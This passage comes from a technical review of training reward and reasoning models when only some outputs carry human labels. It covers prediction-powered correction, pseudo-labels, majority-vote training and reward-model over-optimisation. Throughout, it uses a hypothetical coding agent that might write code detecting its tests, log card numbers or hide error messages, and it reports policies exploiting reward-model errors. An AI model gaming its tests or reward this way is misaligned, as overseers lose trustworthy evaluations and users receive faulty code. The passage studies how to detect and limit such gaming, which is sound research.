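Suppose half of the software changes deserve a 1 and half a 0, p = 1%, and the reward model's average squared error is 0.02. The variance per episode is 0.25 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.23, so the typical error in the average score over 100,000 episodes is 0.47 percentage points. Without a reward model, the overseer would have to label about 11,200 episodes instead of 1,000 to match that precision.

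| Reward model | Average squared error | Variance per episode | What 1,000 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts 0 | 0.50 | 49.75 | 500 |
| Always predicts 0.5 | 0.25 | 25.00 | 1,000 |
| Predicts 0 or 1, wrong 10% of the time | 0.10 | 10.15 | 2,500 |
| Predicts 0 or 1, wrong 5% of the time | 0.05 | 5.20 | 4,800 |
| Predicts 0 or 1, wrong 2% of the time | 0.02 | 2.23 | 11,200 |
| Never wrong | 0 | 0.25 | 100,000 |

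The first two rows are the weighted rewards from the section on random labelling, before and after subtracting 0.5. The last column measures how precisely the developer knows the average score. A policy learns from differences between episodes, so its gain may be larger or smaller than the gain in that column.

The correction gives the correct average reward even where the reward model is badly wrong. Suppose the model gives 0.95 to every change that writes card numbers to a log file, and the expert would give each one 0. The 99% of these episodes that are unlabelled get a reward of 0.95, and the labelled 1% get 0.95 − 0.95/0.01 = −94.05. The average is 0.99 × 0.95 − 0.01 × 94.05 = 0, which matches the expert's score. Random labelling therefore corrects confident mistakes that active selection misses, though on average 99 such changes earn 0.95 each before the first penalty.

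Many training algorithms multiply the reward by the adjustment that would make the episode's actions more likely, so an unbiased reward makes each training step correct on average. This guarantee no longer strictly holds if the developer clips extreme rewards such as −94, as many do to keep training stable. Uncorrected predictions make training much smoother, and every training experiment in this section used them, but the policy can learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

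Comparisons need a small change, because they do not fix a zero point for the rewards. The developer can instead correct the predicted probability that the overseer prefers A, counting the actual verdict as 1 if the overseer prefers A and 0 if not. If some episodes are more likely to be selected than others, the developer replaces p with each episode's own chance of selection.

### Keeping the label out of the prediction

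The proof assumes that the reward model was not trained on the labels used to correct it. Suppose the model memorises its 1,000 labelled episodes and overrates the other 99,000 by an average of 0.1. On every labelled episode, r̂ equals r, so the correction is zero. The estimated average is then almost 0.1 too high, and comparing the model's predictions with those labels does not reveal the error.

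The developer can avoid this by scoring each new batch and applying the corrections before refitting the reward model on that batch's labels. For a fixed set of episodes, the developer can split all of them, labelled and unlabelled, into ten groups and score each group with a model trained on labels from the other nine. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) presents a method for using the same labels both to train a predictor and to correct its errors. The method consistently gave more precise results than training on some of the labels and using only the rest for correction.

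Statisticians had introduced the general approach earlier that year in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). They tested it on several real datasets and compared it with treating the predictions as true labels. In every case, the uncorrected predictions gave a confidence interval that missed the true value.

Correction can still make the estimate noisier if the reward model is poor. Suppose the model predicts 0 or 1 and is wrong 30% of the time. Its average squared error is 0.30, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 0.5. The estimate from 1,000 labels is then only as precise as one from 835 labels without the model. If the developer moves the model's predictions from 1 and 0 to 0.7 and 0.3, the error falls to 0.21 and the 1,000 labels are equivalent to about 1,190.

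Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, described a way to choose this adjustment automatically. It multiplies the predictions by a weight, λ, where 0 ignores them and 1 uses them in full. The estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes when applying the method to evaluating AI systems. PPI++ appeared to be almost never worse than using the labels alone, but it estimates the best weight from the same few labels, which adds error. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated when this error outweighs the benefit. For normally distributed data with n labels, PPI++ improves on the labels alone only if the correlation between predictions and true scores is at least 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.35 for ten labels but only 0.03 for a thousand, so the problem matters mainly in small pilots.

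The variance formula also helps in planning how many episodes the overseer should label. Estimating the average score over 100,000 episodes to within a typical error of one percentage point takes 2,500 overseer labels without a reward model, but only about 205 if the model's average squared error is 0.02. However, 205 labels might be too few to train a reward model that accurate. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives similar formulas for planning studies, and warns that researchers who count predictions as true labels will plan for too few labels.

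### When labels exist only in some settings

Unlabelled episodes can help train the reward model as well as be scored by it. In *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016) studied a case where rewards are available in some settings but not in others. For example, a self-driving car might get a score for every drive on a closed course but for none on public roads.

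The S3G method first trains a policy in the labelled settings and records its behaviour. It then looks for a reward function that scores this behaviour higher than the current policy's behaviour in the unlabelled settings. The policy trains on that reward and produces new behaviour, and the search repeats. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward that explains observed behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning usually starts from human demonstrations, but S3G uses the system's own earlier successes instead.

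Finn and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that received no rewards in harder conditions, such as a wall 50 cm high instead of 20 cm. The table gives success rates across a wide range of conditions.

| Task | Trained only where rewards exist | Reward model fitted to the known rewards | S3G | Trained with true rewards everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer around an obstacle | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
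| Move a robot arm to a target | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| Jump over a wall | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

On two of the three tasks, extra training with an ordinary reward model gave worse results than no extra training, because the model had been trained only on the easier conditions and its predictions were unreliable elsewhere. S3G avoided this problem by using the unlabelled episodes to shape the reward itself. On those two tasks it also beat training on the true reward, apparently because its learned reward gave more guidance on the way to the goal. In a version of the arm task where the robot located the target from an image, S3G raised the success rate from 69% to 92%.

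Random selection removes much of this difficulty, because it draws labels from every setting where the policy works. The results are more worrying for developers who can get labels only from certain customers or on certain kinds of request. For example, if the software agent's reward model is trained only on reviews of small shops' payment pages, it may misjudge a bank's payment pages.

### Treating unlabelled episodes as failures

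In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) used unlabelled episodes more crudely. They recorded about 8,000 episodes for each of four tasks in which a simulated robot arm moved objects, for example into a box, and trained the policy on the recordings alone. To train the reward model, they labelled every moment of 16 to 47 successful episodes as solved or not solved, and assumed that the unlabelled episodes contained no success.

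That assumption was false, since some of the unlabelled episodes succeeded. The method can still work because all the errors count successes as failures. Suppose the training data contain 40 similar moments in which the object is in the box, 10 labelled as solved and 30 wrongly assumed to be failures. The reward model will predict about 0.25 for such moments. That is too low, but it is well above the prediction of nearly zero for moments when the object is on the table, so the policy still gets more reward for putting the object in the box.

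Policies performed nearly as well as those trained on true rewards when the unlabelled episodes were included. When these episodes were left out, the reward model sometimes produced a policy no better than plain imitation of the successful episodes, and even eight times as many labels seldom closed the gap. The researchers also tried labelling whole episodes as successful without marking when the success occurred, and about 180 to 370 of these simpler labels did about as well as the few detailed ones.

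These numbers don't include all the labelling. To choose between versions of the reward model, Konyushkova and colleagues labelled another 59 to 101 episodes per task, more than they labelled in detail for training. A developer should include such checks in the label budget.

The same reward model could also succeed with one training algorithm and fail with another. An algorithm that mostly imitated the better recorded actions did nearly as well with predicted rewards as with true ones. Another, which relied on the rewards more directly, made reasonable progress on two of the tasks with true rewards but learned nothing useful from predicted ones. The researchers suspected that staying close to recorded actions limits the damage from a wrong prediction, but they had not tested this.

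### Pseudo-labels and cropped clips

A pseudo-label is a guess used in place of the missing verdict, such as a reasoning model's majority answer or the reward model's prediction. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) added pseudo-labels to an existing method for learning from comparisons. When the reward model assigned a probability above 99% (99.9% on some tasks) to one of two unlabelled clips being better, the method trained the reward model on that prediction as if it were a real label.

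The model cannot learn anything new about the overseer from its own guess. If it is 99% sure, the loss is only 0.01, compared with 0.69 for an even guess, so training on the same example again changes the model very little. *SURF* makes the guess more useful by changing the example. The model labels a pair of full clips, then trains on shorter pieces cut from them at random. It has to reach the same judgment from less information, which discourages it from relying on accidental details. *SURF* also crops the clips that the overseer labelled, so one comparison yields many slightly different training examples.

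On a task in which a robot arm opens a window, *SURF* matched training on the true reward with 400 comparisons, while the method it built on needed 2,500. It also matched the true reward on three of the other five arm tasks. In a walking task, pseudo-labels and cropping each helped on their own, and the combined gain was largest with 50 or 100 comparisons. Lowering the confidence threshold to 95% hurt performance, and training on seven unlabelled clips for every labelled one did slightly worse than using fewer.

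All the comparisons came from a program that applied the true reward without mistakes, so the experiments do not test how pseudo-labels behave when people are inconsistent. A high threshold also does not filter out confident mistakes. If the reward model gives a 99.5% probability that an episode that logs card numbers is better than a safe one, that prediction becomes a pseudo-label, and training on it pushes the probability even higher.

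Cropping carries a separate risk for the software agent, because the expert may reject a 500-line change over a single line. If a 400-line crop leaves out that line, the reward model learns to penalise good code. The risk is smaller for a walking robot, where one second of movement looks much like the next, so a shorter clip probably deserves the same verdict.

More recently, *Shaping Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Huang and Sun, 2025) applied pseudo-labels to tasks that rarely give rewards. Its model learns from the few rewarded steps, then assigns rewards to similar unrewarded steps if it is confident and its prediction stays the same under small changes to the input. In some of the sparsest environments, the method's best scores were up to twice those of methods that learned from the rewarded steps alone. However, a zero in these tasks is a real score, not a missing one.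 The added rewards help the policy explore, and the experiments do not measure whether the model can predict a missing judgment.

### Cheap signals that predict the label

An episode often produces evidence about its quality that costs almost nothing to collect. For the software agent, this includes whether the tests passed and whether the customer kept the change. The developer can give these signals to the reward model as extra inputs and train it on the expert's labels to learn how much weight each signal should get.

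Suppose half of the changes are good. The tests pass for 90% of good changes and 40% of bad ones, and customers keep 95% of good changes and 20% of bad ones unaltered for a week. Assume the two signals are independent given whether a change is good. The table shows the effect of the best predictions from these signals, with p = 1% and 100,000 episodes.

| Signals used | Average squared error | What 1,000 labels are worth |
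|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 1,000 |
| Tests | 0.18 | 1,400 |
| Tests and customer behaviour | 0.09 | 2,900 |

These signals would be dangerous as rewards on their own, since the agent could write code that detects the tests. The corrected estimate makes them safer. If the agent starts to cheat, passing tests will predict the expert's score less well, so the estimate will become noisier, but it will still be right on average. If the corrections suddenly grow, the agent may have found a way to get bad code past the tests.

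A developer can also generate labels from prior knowledge. Ibarz and colleagues had recordings of people playing the games, and assumed that any clip of a person was better than a clip from the policy before its main training. Each comparison in the first batch involved two clips from this early policy. Pairing each of these with a randomly chosen clip of a person gave two more labelled comparisons without further queries to the overseer. Later batches gave no extra comparisons. On the exploration game Private Eye, learning from preferences produced a much worse policy than imitation alone, except when the researchers added these automatic labels. The assumption depends on the player's skill. On Enduro, where the human expert played relatively poorly, using the recordings in training harmed performance.

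Some of the best signals arrive late, such as which changes customers have kept after a week. Instead of waiting for them, the developer can train immediately on the test results and the expert's labels, and use the customers' behaviour when next refitting the reward model.

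## Training reasoning models when only some answers are checked

A program can easily mark answers to a maths question once someone has worked out the correct one, so the expensive label is the answer key. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each question, a program checks each one against the key, and training makes the better-than-average answers more likely. Keys for hard or specialised questions take an expert's time, so a developer may have them for only some questions.

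The usual training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

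### How a wrong majority reinforces itself

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12, and the model answers 15, 15, 15, 12 and 9. Without an answer key, the developer can use the majority answer, 15, as a pseudo-label.

| Answer | Reward from the key | Advantage | Reward from the vote | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (three times) | 0 | −0.50 | 1 | +0.82 |
| 12 | 1 | +2.00 | 0 | −1.22 |
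| 9 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −1.22 |

Training on the majority vote rewards the mistake and penalises the only correct answer, so the next vote is more likely to be wrong. If the model answers only 15 (wrong) or 12 (correct), and 60% of its answers are 15, a vote of five picks 15 in 68% of cases. Once training raises that share to 80%, the vote picks 15 in 94% of cases. Training strengthens a correct majority in the same way, which is why voting often improves a model at first.

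Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, found that models trained on majority votes for maths questions improved for a while and then got much worse. The votes had been losing accuracy before performance dropped. When the researchers removed every question with a wrong vote, performance stayed stable, so the wrong votes were probably the main cause of the drop. A developer can't use this remedy, because finding all the wrong votes requires the full answer key.

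Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that wrong votes do less damage than they appear to when each question is considered alone. Each training step adds up the adjustments from many questions, and a question's own adjustment accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. In the first batch of 256 questions for a four-billion-parameter model, the vote was wrong on 76. They estimate that the combined step still raised the expected true reward on 82% of those questions.

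Wrong votes cancel out if they push the model in unrelated directions. Reversing up to 30% of the true rewards at random left the expected direction of the training step unchanged, but reversing the same share by a single rule that targeted the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones destroyed it. Egashira and colleagues found the same difference between random and systematic errors in faulty judges.

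Training on true labels still gave better results, and Wilson and colleagues do not claim that votes can fully replace answer keys. They expect voting to fail where many questions share a misconception or the model returns to the same questions until the errors build up. The errors also need large batches to cancel out. For the four-billion-parameter model, the shared signal began to outweigh the noise at around 37 to 50 questions. Wilson and colleagues used 256 questions per step, whereas Wang and colleagues used 32 and went through the whole set twice. These differences may explain part of the collapse, but neither group tested this.

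### Why a few random labels barely help

The obvious remedy is to obtain answer keys for a random share of the questions and use votes for the rest. Wang and colleagues tried this on a four-billion-parameter model, with labels for 20% of the questions, and measured average accuracy on six maths benchmarks. Accuracy was 41.14% with full labels, 32.03% with no labels and 32.15% with the mixture, so labelling a fifth of the questions gave about 1% of the improvement that full labelling gave.

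Suppose the vote is right on 60 of 100 questions, and the developer buys labels for 20 of the 100, chosen at random. About 12 of those labels go to questions where the vote was already right and change nothing. The other eight or so correct a mistake, leaving about 32 questions that still reward a wrong answer, which is more than the number of labels bought.

Training on only the 20 labelled questions removes all 32 wrong rewards. It also discards 48 correct votes, but these mostly reinforce answers the model already tends to give, while the wrong rewards can compound as training goes on. Wang and colleagues found that training on labelled questions alone consistently beat mixing them with votes, whether they chose the questions to label at random or by any of three other methods.

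*TRAPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled questions. Training on the labels alone gave an average of 39.4%, and adding majority votes on the unlabelled questions lowered it to 39.2%. The best simple mixture rewarded the model for confidence on unlabelled questions rather than agreement with the majority, and it added only 0.6 points. Using majority votes on 1,000 unlabelled questions from subjects other than maths lowered the maths average to 35.2%.

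### Deciding which votes to trust

TraPO, a method from Yang and colleagues, is designed to keep only the reliable votes by comparing how the model learns different questions. After each pass through the data, it records a pass rate for every question. This is the share of the model's answers that match the answer key if the question is labelled, or the majority answer if it isn't. TraPO then uses cosine similarity to measure how closely each unlabelled question's pass-rate history follows the average history of the labelled ones. This measure compares the shapes of two histories and ignores their overall size.

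Suppose the average labelled question goes from a pass rate of 20% to 40% and then 60%.

| History of an unlabelled question | Similarity to the labelled average |
|---|---|
| 30%, 50%, 70% | 0.997 |
| 60%, 80%, 100% | 0.98 |
| 60%, 60%, 60% | 0.93 |
| 90%, 60%, 30% | 0.71 |

TraPO trains on the most similar questions, plus any others above a fixed threshold. As the second row shows, a model that becomes steadily more certain of a wrong answer could produce the same history as one learning the right answer. TraPO reduces this risk by training only on labelled questions during a warm-up period, so early wrong votes cannot reinforce themselves while it collects the histories.

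Yang and colleagues tested the method on a maths model with seven billion parameters.

| Training questions | Average on six maths benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 19.0% |
| 45,000 unlabelled, best method without labels | 38.3% |
| 1,000 labelled | 39.4% |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, best simple mixture | 40.0% |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, TraPO | 42.6% |
| 4,000 labelled | 43.1% |
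| 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled, TraPO | 45.6% |
| 45,000 labelled | 45.5% |

The TraPO paper claims that TraPO with 4,000 labels beat the model with 45,000 on all benchmarks, but its results show TraPO behind on two of the maths tests, AIME 2024 and AMC, and level on a third. TraPO led by 0.1 points on the maths average and by 2.4 points on three tests of other kinds of reasoning. Most of the improvement in maths came from the 4,000 labels, which raised the average by 24.1 points without any unlabelled questions. Adding the 12,000 unlabelled questions raised it by another 2.5.

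Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *GeoMin* that TraPO's filter was too strict. A single question's pass rate often goes up and down even when the vote is right, so the rate may not follow the average for labelled questions. In their rerun, TraPO kept only 12.3% of the questions with correct votes, and about 18% of the votes it kept were wrong.

GeoMin looks inside the model instead. As a language model reads or writes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which can be treated as a direction in space. GeoMin works in two stages:

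1. It trains for 100 steps on labelled questions alone and learns which directions are typical of correct and incorrect answers. Questions on which the two are hard to tell apart get three times the usual weight.
2. It scores each unlabelled question by whether the majority answers point in the direction typical of correct answers and the minority answers in the direction typical of wrong ones. It then sorts the scores into two clusters, trains on the higher one along with the labelled questions, and keeps updating the directions from the labelled answers.

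GeoMin kept 88.5% of the correct votes, and 89.5% of the votes it kept were correct. If 600 of 1,000 unlabelled questions had correct votes, GeoMin would keep about 531 correct votes and 62 wrong ones, compared with about 74 correct and 16 wrong for TraPO.

| Training of an eight-billion-parameter model | Maths average | Other reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 42.7% | 67.0% |
| 10% labelled, votes for the rest | 43.2% | 67.8% |
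| 10% labelled, TraPO | 43.8% | 67.2% |
| 10% labelled, GeoMin without its second stage | 46.2% | 67.0% |
| 10% labelled, GeoMin | 47.9% | 69.5% |
| All labelled | 46.7% | 70.0% |

GeoMin beat full labelling on maths, but the fourth row matters more for a developer's budget. It shows that GeoMin without its second stage, trained only on the labelled 10% of questions, still came within 0.5 points of full labelling on maths. Adding the unlabelled 90% raised the score by 1.7 points. The comparison with full labelling doesn't isolate the effect of using fewer labels, because GeoMin also gave extra weight to confusing questions, while the fully labelled model apparently trained in the ordinary way.

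Other filters rely on a separate judge. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) describes training a verifier on a few labelled questions. The developer then trains the model to imitate the unlabelled answers that the verifier accepts with little uncertainty, instead of using reinforcement learning. *Range-GRPO* (2026) combines a language-model judge's scores with a few labelled examples to estimate a range for each missing reward. A wide range indicates that the judge's score is unreliable.

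### Buying labels where the vote misleads

TraPO and GeoMin start from a given set of labelled questions. Wang and colleagues let the developer choose which questions to label during training, and value each label by the corrective advantage gap. This is the distance between the advantages that a group of answers would get from the key and those it gets from the vote:

gap = √( sum over all answers of (advantage from the key − advantage from the vote)² )

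The table works out the gap for five groups of answers to the question whose correct answer is 12.

| Model's answers | Gap |
|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 15, 9 | 0 |
| 15, 15, 15, 15, 15 | 0 |
| 15, 15, 15, 9, 7 | 2.24 |
| 15, 15, 15, 12, 9 | 4.02 |
| 15, 15, 15, 12, 12 | 4.47 |

A label changes the advantages most when the majority answer is wrong and all the minority answers are right, because it reverses every advantage. If none of the answers is right, the label can only cancel the reward wrongly given to the majority answer. If all the answers make the same mistake, the label doesn't change the advantages, because GRPO has no better answer to compare them with.

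Calculating the gap takes the very label that the developer is deciding whether to buy. The researchers' method, CARE, therefore predicts it with two small neural networks. In each round of training, CARE does the following:

1. The model writes eight answers to each question, and the most common answer becomes the vote.
2. The first network predicts whether the vote is right from the model's hidden states, the lengths of the answers and the way the votes split.
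3. CARE keeps the votes that this network trusts most (25% of questions for the four-billion-parameter model) and reduces their influence in line with the remaining doubt.
4. For the other questions, the second network predicts how many of the minority answers are correct, which gives an expected gap. The developer buys labels for the questions with the largest expected gaps, up to 20% of all questions.
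5. The remaining 55% play no part in the update. Both networks then learn from the new labels.

The table gives average accuracy on the six maths benchmarks for three sizes of model, in billions of parameters.

| Labels | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, votes only | 23.18% | 32.03% | 36.52% |
| Random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.86% | 32.15% | 35.46% |
| 20% with the largest true gaps, votes for the rest | 22.76% | 34.95% | 39.51% |
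| 20% chosen by CARE | 25.67% | 37.07% | 43.59% |
| All questions | 26.69% | 41.14% | 44.59% |

CARE recovered 55% of the difference in performance between no labels and full labels on the four-billion-parameter model, and 88% on the largest model. Random labels with votes did worse than no labels on the smallest and largest models, perhaps by chance.

CARE also beat the rule that used the true gaps, although CARE could only predict them. Training under that rule still included all the other votes, even the wrong ones, so much of CARE's advantage seems to come from leaving out doubtful questions. The labels CARE chose also mattered, since performance fell when the researchers either replaced the second network with random selection among the distrusted questions or removed the trusted votes.

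Like the selection rules based on a reward model's uncertainty, CARE needs a small share of labels on randomly chosen questions to catch confident mistakes. In CARE, these are wrong votes that its first network rates as reliable. That network is trained only on labels for questions where it rated the vote as unreliable.

Wang and colleagues aim to maximise the performance of the best version of the model at any point in training. Their label budget does not count the labels needed to pick that version, as in the robot-arm experiments of Konyushkova and colleagues.

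*DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a software framework that runs TraPO, GeoMin and several related methods on common code. It includes PivotTrace, a different method that chooses which questions to label before training starts. PivotTrace ranks questions by uncertainty, treating a question as more uncertain when the model's reasoning has many turning points. The developer labels a few questions across the ranking to learn where the model starts to fail, then discards the easiest questions, uses votes for the middle ones and obtains answer keys for the hardest. A four-billion-parameter model trained on 57.9% of the questions, with keys for 29.3% of the full set, scored 0.3 points higher on maths than when trained on every question with full labels.

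### Where the results conflict

In all the comparisons, adding unfiltered votes to a few labels gains little and can do harm. One of the DE-Venus tests is from outside maths and has a model assign credit limits to loan applicants. The developers had 500 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled cases. They reported accuracy relative to training on the labels alone, which they set to 100, and withheld the actual figures. Adding majority votes lowered the result to 97, while TraPO raised it to 111 and GeoMin to 114.

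The size of TraPO's benefit is much less certain. Its developers reported that it scored 2.6 points higher than the best simple mixture. Zhu and colleagues measured a gain of only 0.6 points on their main model, and on a smaller one TraPO scored 39.1%, below the 40.8% for labels combined with ordinary votes. The questions and models differed, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but someone using TraPO can't count on the larger gain.

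It is also unclear whether a few labels can match a full set. With 10% of the labels, GeoMin beat the fully labelled model on maths. CARE with 20% stayed about four points behind full labelling on the four-billion-parameter model, and needed 40% to match it on the smallest model. Wang and colleagues did not test TraPO or GeoMin. Their semi-supervised baseline combined randomly chosen labels with ordinary votes, so these results don't show whether CARE's choice of labels beats GeoMin's use of the unlabelled questions.

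Shenzhi Yang and Guangcheng Zhu are listed first on the TraPO, GeoMin and DE-Venus papers, so the results have had little independent checking. The papers also report different scores for full labelling on other kinds of reasoning. The score is 70.0% in the original GeoMin paper, slightly above GeoMin's 69.5%, but 69.0% in *DE-Venus*, which puts GeoMin slightly ahead.

Finally, the methods drop different questions. CARE drops doubtful questions that are unlikely to be worth labeling, and PivotTrace drops questions that the model has probably mastered. Both choices make sense, because a wrong vote can train the model toward a wrong answer, and a question that the model always answers correctly uses computing time without producing any advantages.

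### When every attempt needs its own review

These savings do not carry over directly to the software agent, because one answer key works for every attempt at a question, while an expert's review of a payment page covers only that page. Wang and colleagues had their models write eight answers per question and went through the questions twice, so each key was used to grade 16 attempts. Suppose the agent completes 100,000 episodes, as eight attempts at each of 12,500 requests. A 20% budget would then mean 20,000 expert reviews, compared with 2,500 answer keys for the same number of attempts at maths questions.

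GRPO also needs rewards for several attempts at the same request. If the expert reviews each episode independently with a probability of 1%, only about one in 370 groups of eight attempts will contain two or more reviews. A developer can solve this by choosing 1% of requests at random and having the expert review all eight attempts at each. Every episode still has a 1% chance of review, and the expert has to understand each request only once. The developer could instead use a reward model to fill in the missing rewards.

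Voting is also harder for payment pages than for maths answers, which can be compared as numbers, because two good pages rarely contain the same code. The developer could run all eight versions on the same test orders and take a majority vote on the results. But if every version processes the orders correctly and also writes the card numbers to a log file, the results will all match and the vote will not reveal the fault.

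The experiments cover a narrow range of tasks and models. Most measure average accuracy in maths and logic, on models with at most eight billion parameters. The program checks only the final answer, so a model can earn the full reward for faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

*DE-Venus* comes closest to testing harmful behaviour. It trains a model to refuse requests designed to get around its safety rules. The developers kept 989 of the 3,225 maths and instruction questions in the training mixture. The model stayed within 0.5% of its earlier results on the main safety tests, and training took about 200 steps instead of 600 to 800. But they removed ordinary questions that added little, not labels for harmful actions. In another test, with a medical assistant, they dropped 28% of the training examples because their rewards had not risen, and the improvement in response quality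 shrank by about two-fifths.

A filter such as GeoMin or CARE learns to recognise wrong answers from labelled examples of them. In the maths experiments, wrong answers are so common that even a small labelled set contains plenty. But if no labelled episode contains a particular harmful action, the filter has no example of it to learn from.

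## Keeping labels current as the policy changes

After a month of training, the software agent writes different code, but the reward model still scores it based on the expert's ratings of the old code. Suppose the first version hid error messages in 1% of its code changes. Only about ten of 1,000 labelled changes would hide errors, which may be too few for the reward model to learn to penalize them properly. If it scores them too highly, training makes them more common, and they may soon go from 1% of episodes to half.

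This is reward-model over-optimisation, in which the predicted reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. An example from 2017 is the Pong agent that trained only on early labels and repeated the same rally indefinitely. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which a reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, so the policy kept apologising and training collapsed.

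Even with unlimited labels on the old policy's outputs, training may miss the best policy. A reward model usually can't match the expert's standards exactly, so it fits the most common episodes in its training data best. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) showed that the reward model that best fits the old policy's outputs is generally not the one that best fits the new policy's.

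Their remedy is to reweight the old labels instead of buying new ones:

weight = chance that the current policy produces the episode / chance that the old policy did

Suppose the share of changes that hide errors has risen from 1% to 50%. Reweighting gives each old label on such a change 50 times its original weight, and every other label about half. Ten of the 1,000 labels then carry half of the total weight, and the full set is only about as informative as 40 new labels. If a new habit appears in none of the labelled episodes, reweighting can't reveal what the expert thinks of it. Still, Ackermann and colleagues report that reweighting beat standard training on a summarising task and a chatbot task without any new labels.

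### How true reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the problem with a simulated overseer. A six-billion-parameter reward model supplied the "true" scores and labelled pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, then trained a language model to increase the rewards the smaller models predicted. They could then compare predicted and true reward at every stage. With human overseers, this would have required far too many labels.

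They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is larger the more its outputs differ from the original ones. Writing d for the square root of this divergence, they found that the true reward R followed:

R = d × (α − β log d)

The constants α and β are fitted to the results. The first term is the gain from following the reward model, and the second is the growing loss from exploiting its mistakes. The true reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The table uses invented values, α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, and sets the starting policy's reward to zero.

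| Distance from the starting policy (d) | True reward |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 |
| 7.4 (the peak) | 1.48 |
| 12 | 1.24 |
| 20 | 0.02 |
| 25 | −1.09 |

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models predicted the labels little better than chance. Above that, more labels raised the true reward and reduced over-optimisation. Quadrupling the number of labels helped substantially, but training on the same labels four times gave no improvement. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy had much the same effect as stopping training early, although the researchers suspected this depended on their settings.

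Training the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits these methods surprisingly well.

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the value of fresh labels. If the developer splits training into k rounds and fits a new reward model in each, the true reward is βd log k higher than with a single round. In the example, one round that takes the policy to a distance of 12 yields 1.24, while four rounds of distance 3 yield a total of 4.56. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues had not tested either assumption over several rounds.

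### What fresh labels have achieved

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a small language model and another simulated overseer. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point, but by the fourth it stayed positive at similar distances. The gap between predicted and true reward narrowed with each round but never closed, and most methods improved little after the third.

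They also compared ways of using the accumulated labels. Training the reward model on all of them worked better than using only the newest or a fixed-size mixture of old and new. The full set was also the largest, so some of its advantage probably came from quantity. Christiano and colleagues had discarded older labels in their Atari experiments, but a developer who pays $150 for each review has good reason to keep them.

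The policy was harder to repair than the reward model. When Wolf and colleagues started each round with the policy from the previous one, it over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover in the next two. Restarting every round from the original policy was the most reliable approach, though it discards useful learning along with unwanted behaviour. A developer should therefore save earlier versions of the policy.

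Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, updated the models much more often. They trained a language model with nine billion parameters and compared four schedules:

- collect all the labels from the starting policy, then train;
- collect 25,600 labels at a time, retraining both the reward model and the policy from their starting points after each batch;
- update both models after every 64 labels;
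- do the same, but label the pairs of answers on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most.

The last method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the first method with 200,000. Active selection contributed to that tenfold reduction, so fresh labels don't account for all of it. The labels again came from a simulated overseer, which could answer immediately. The thousandfold reduction at a million labels is an extrapolation well beyond the experiment.

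Frequent updates also posed a problem, as earlier methods of this kind improved for a while and then got much worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal, which slightly reinforces whatever answers the policy already gives.

Updating the reward model without the overseer is riskier. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and its evaluator can settle on the same shortcuts if they adapt to each other without outside information. One safeguard, described in *AERO* (2026), is to train the reward models only on the overseer's labels, while the policy trains on both those labels and the reward models' confident guesses. This stops the reward models from reinforcing their own mistakes, which can happen when they train on their own guesses.

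### Checking each round against a fresh sample

Labels on the current policy's work also show whether the reward model is still accurate. A high accuracy on old labels can't show this, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains. The developer can build the check into every round:

1. Save the current policy, let it complete a batch of episodes and record the reward model's prediction for each.
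2. Choose a random share of the finished episodes and have the expert score them without seeing the predictions.
3. Compare the average prediction with the average score on those same episodes, both overall and for each common kind of episode.
4. If the two agree within the sampling error, add the new labels to the old ones, refit the reward model and continue.
5. If the gap has grown, stop training on the current predictions. Buy more labels where the gap is largest, refit the reward model and resume from the last version of the policy that passed the check, with less training between checks.

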